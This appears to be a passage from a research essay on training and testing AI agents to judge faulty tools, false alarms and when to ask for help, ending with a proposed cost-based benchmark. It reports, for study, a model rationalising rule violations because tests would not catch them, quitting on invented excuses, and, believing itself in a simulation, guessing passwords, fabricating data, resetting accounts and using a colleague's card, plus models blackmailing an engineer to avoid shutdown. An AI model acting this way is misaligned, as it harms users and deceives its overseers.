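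The score doesn't predict harmful actions well. Mythos 5 did better on it than Opus 4.7, but in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7. Every scenario also tempts the model to explain away a risk, so a model that assumed the worst about everything could get a perfect score even though it would be useless at work.

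Anthropic then searched its training data for the habit's origin. A classifier flagged mild forms of the habit in roughly 2% to 4% of training attempts. In the most common form, found in 42% of the flagged attempts, the model argued that a violation didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check for it. In another 19%, the model invented an excuse to give up, so biased reasoning can make an agent stop too early as well as too late. The rates stayed flat or fell over training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward the habit.

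In a rarer pattern that was closer to the incidents, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of its training attempts. The cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had become unsolvable because of a flaw. While trying to complete these tasks, the model guessed passwords, made up data, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid with a colleague's credit card.

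The model was right that these websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so many training tasks are simulations, models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. The model may have learned a base rate that is correct in training but badly wrong outside it. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks. But a developer can't make all of training real, so the model also has to learn that suspecting a simulation doesn't permit it to do things it otherwise wouldn't.

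#### Teaching a model to accept failure

Anthropic uses the term "alignment environments" for the tasks that reward stopping. Some are ordinary tasks with an added legitimate obstacle that makes them impossible, and they reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had early versions of these when it trained Mythos 5, and trained the model both with and without them. Weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now considers a mistake.

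In a later experiment, researchers resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, this time with a broader set of alignment environments. The model's biased-reasoning score fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1 in this comparison.

This is some of the best evidence that training can reduce the problem, but it comes from a single pair of training runs. The released version was also penalized in training for asking unnecessary questions, which may account for part of the difference. Anthropic no longer thinks the alignment environments did much to make the model lazy. A developer could test for this effect by pairing each impossible task with a solvable one that looks the same at the start, and counting how often the model gives up on each.

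### Does the training carry over to new situations?

Faults in real use will differ from those in training, so an agent has to learn more than a list of known faults. The clearest warning comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a different problem. It describes an attempt to stop Claude models from taking unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

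Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced misconduct in the test only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, so the test result made the model look safer than it was.

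Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better than training on near-copies of the test. About 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct in the test as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model also did better in a broad audit. The quality of the explanations was important. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to match its constitution, misconduct rose to 19%.

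These results are about ethics, and nobody appears to have tried the same approach with faulty inputs, though it would be easy to do. In a training example, an engineer could ask whether to restore a database after one query returned a count of zero, and the assistant could explain how often such counts are wrong, what an independent check would show and which actions are reversible. Researchers could then test whether this training improves how the model handles a faulty sensor or a forged memo, neither of which it saw in training.

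Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding variety to ordinary safety conversations improved results in the dilemmas. They added tool descriptions and more complex instructions, which helped even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

The direct evidence on faulty tools is mixed. AgentRobustBench shows some transfer to a new type of fault, but all of those faults are obvious. Bench2Robust tested new kinds of work with familiar faults. Without notes for the new domain, the model trained on retail tasks gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general tool-use test, with no clear gain on telecom tasks. *Learning to Act under Noise* tested its models on the same broad types of fault it had trained them on. Developers most need to know what happens when an agent trains only on faults with error messages and then meets faults without them, but none of these studies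 reports this.

### Learning when to ask for help

An agent that can't settle a doubt by itself can ask someone. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how readily eight models do this, using records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive comments and film preferences. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below $1 - 1/4$, or 75%.

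Without instructions about cost, the models behaved very differently. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask once its chance of being right exceeded about 53%. The threshold for GPT-5-nano was 91%, and Llama 3.3 70B tended to ask regardless of its chance of being right. Model size didn't explain these differences. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore get far more or far fewer questions, even with the same instructions. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

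Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning raised it to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B improved only with both, from 62% to 79%. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the stated accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

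The prompt had given the model a figure for how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate the probability the rule requires, which agents seldom have in real work.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) addresses this missing estimate. A weaker model uses signs of its own uncertainty to keep updating the probability that it will complete its task. It hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. The method worked in simulations but failed when the model's confidence was badly calibrated. It is still unclear whether the uncertainty signals from current language models are good enough for the method to work.

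*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains models to ask for help by rewarding each well-aimed question to a person. Its measure, Ask-F1, is meant to discourage both needless questions and failures to ask necessary ones. Better asking was associated with more completed tasks, and the skill transferred between database queries and software engineering. A simple penalty for unnecessary questions, like the one used in training Mythos 5, doesn't discourage failures to ask, because an agent can avoid the penalty completely by never asking anything.

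### A test of the whole judgement

An agent facing an alarm has to estimate whether the alarm is real, decide whether checking is worth the effort, and choose an action that suits the stakes. Existing benchmarks test parts of this. The design below combines those parts, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

1. The alarms come in matched pairs, one real and one false. Both show the agent the same thing, such as a count of zero customers, and differ only in the cause and in what a good check would reveal.
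2. The prompt states the base rate, for example that 1 in 10 of these alarms has been real.
3. The agent can pay for an independent check. It can also pay for a useless one, such as repeating the query through the same connection.
4. The score is the total cost of the agent's false actions, misses and checks.

Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real. The penalty is 1 for acting on a false alarm, 9 for missing a real one, and 0.2 for each check.

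| What the agent does | False actions | Misses | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Never acts | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Uses a perfect check every time | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Uses a check that is right 90% of the time | 9 | 1 | 100 | 38 |
| Repeats the faulty query, then acts | 90 | 0 | 100 | 110 |

Always acting and never acting get the same score because the base rate of 10% is exactly the threshold for acting, 1/(1 + 9). An agent can improve its score only by finding out which alarms are real, not by becoming more suspicious or more trusting in general.

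Accuracy would be a poor score here because the agent that never acts and the agent that uses the 90% check are both right on 90 of the 100 alarms, but the first has a cost of 90 and the second a cost of 38.

Testers can change the stated base rate to see whether the agent takes it into account. If a fraction $p$ of alarms are real, the expected loss is $9p$ from ignoring an alarm, $1 - p$ from acting on it, and 0.2 from a perfect check. Checking is best when between about 2% and 80% of alarms are real. If 1% are real, the agent should ignore the alarm and say so in its report. If 90% are real, it should act at once. An agent that checks every time would lose 20 per 100 alarms in both cases, instead of 9 in the first and 10 in the second.

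With matched pairs, half of the alarms in the test are real even if the prompt says 10%. The tester can give the agent only one alarm per run, so that it can't notice the difference, and then weight the results. For a base rate of 10%, the total loss per 100 alarms is 10 times the average loss on real alarms plus 90 times the average loss on false ones. Matched pairs also make misses easier to measure, because the test can include more real alarms. An agent that misses one in ten real alarms has about a 35% chance of missing none if the test includes only 10, but it would almost certainly miss at least one in a test with 500 pairs.

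The same score can include escalation as a check by a person, with a larger penalty than other checks. A small penalty for each false alarm that the agent discards without reporting would make silent overrides count too. An agent that decides every alarm is part of a test and does nothing scores 90, no better than an agent that believes everything.

In many of the 1,000 tasks in Soni's *ToolFailBench*, tools return correct values that the model wouldn't have guessed, and the benchmark records when the model ignores them. Most work on faulty tools doesn't include such a test. An agent that had learned to distrust every surprising value would do badly on this benchmark.

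| Existing work | What the test could take from it | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Soni | Surprising results that are correct | Surprising results that are wrong |
| ClashEval | True and false versions of the same page | Checks and costs |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Stated probabilities and costs | Faulty inputs |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | Control over whether retrying, switching or stopping is right | Credit for stopping |
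| *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* | Credit for well-aimed questions | Alarms that may be false |
| Anthropic | Grading of how the model interprets evidence | Cases in which dismissing the evidence is right |

A developer who also trains on such pairs should keep some types of fault out of the training, including at least one that gives no obvious sign, and report the drop in performance on those types separately.
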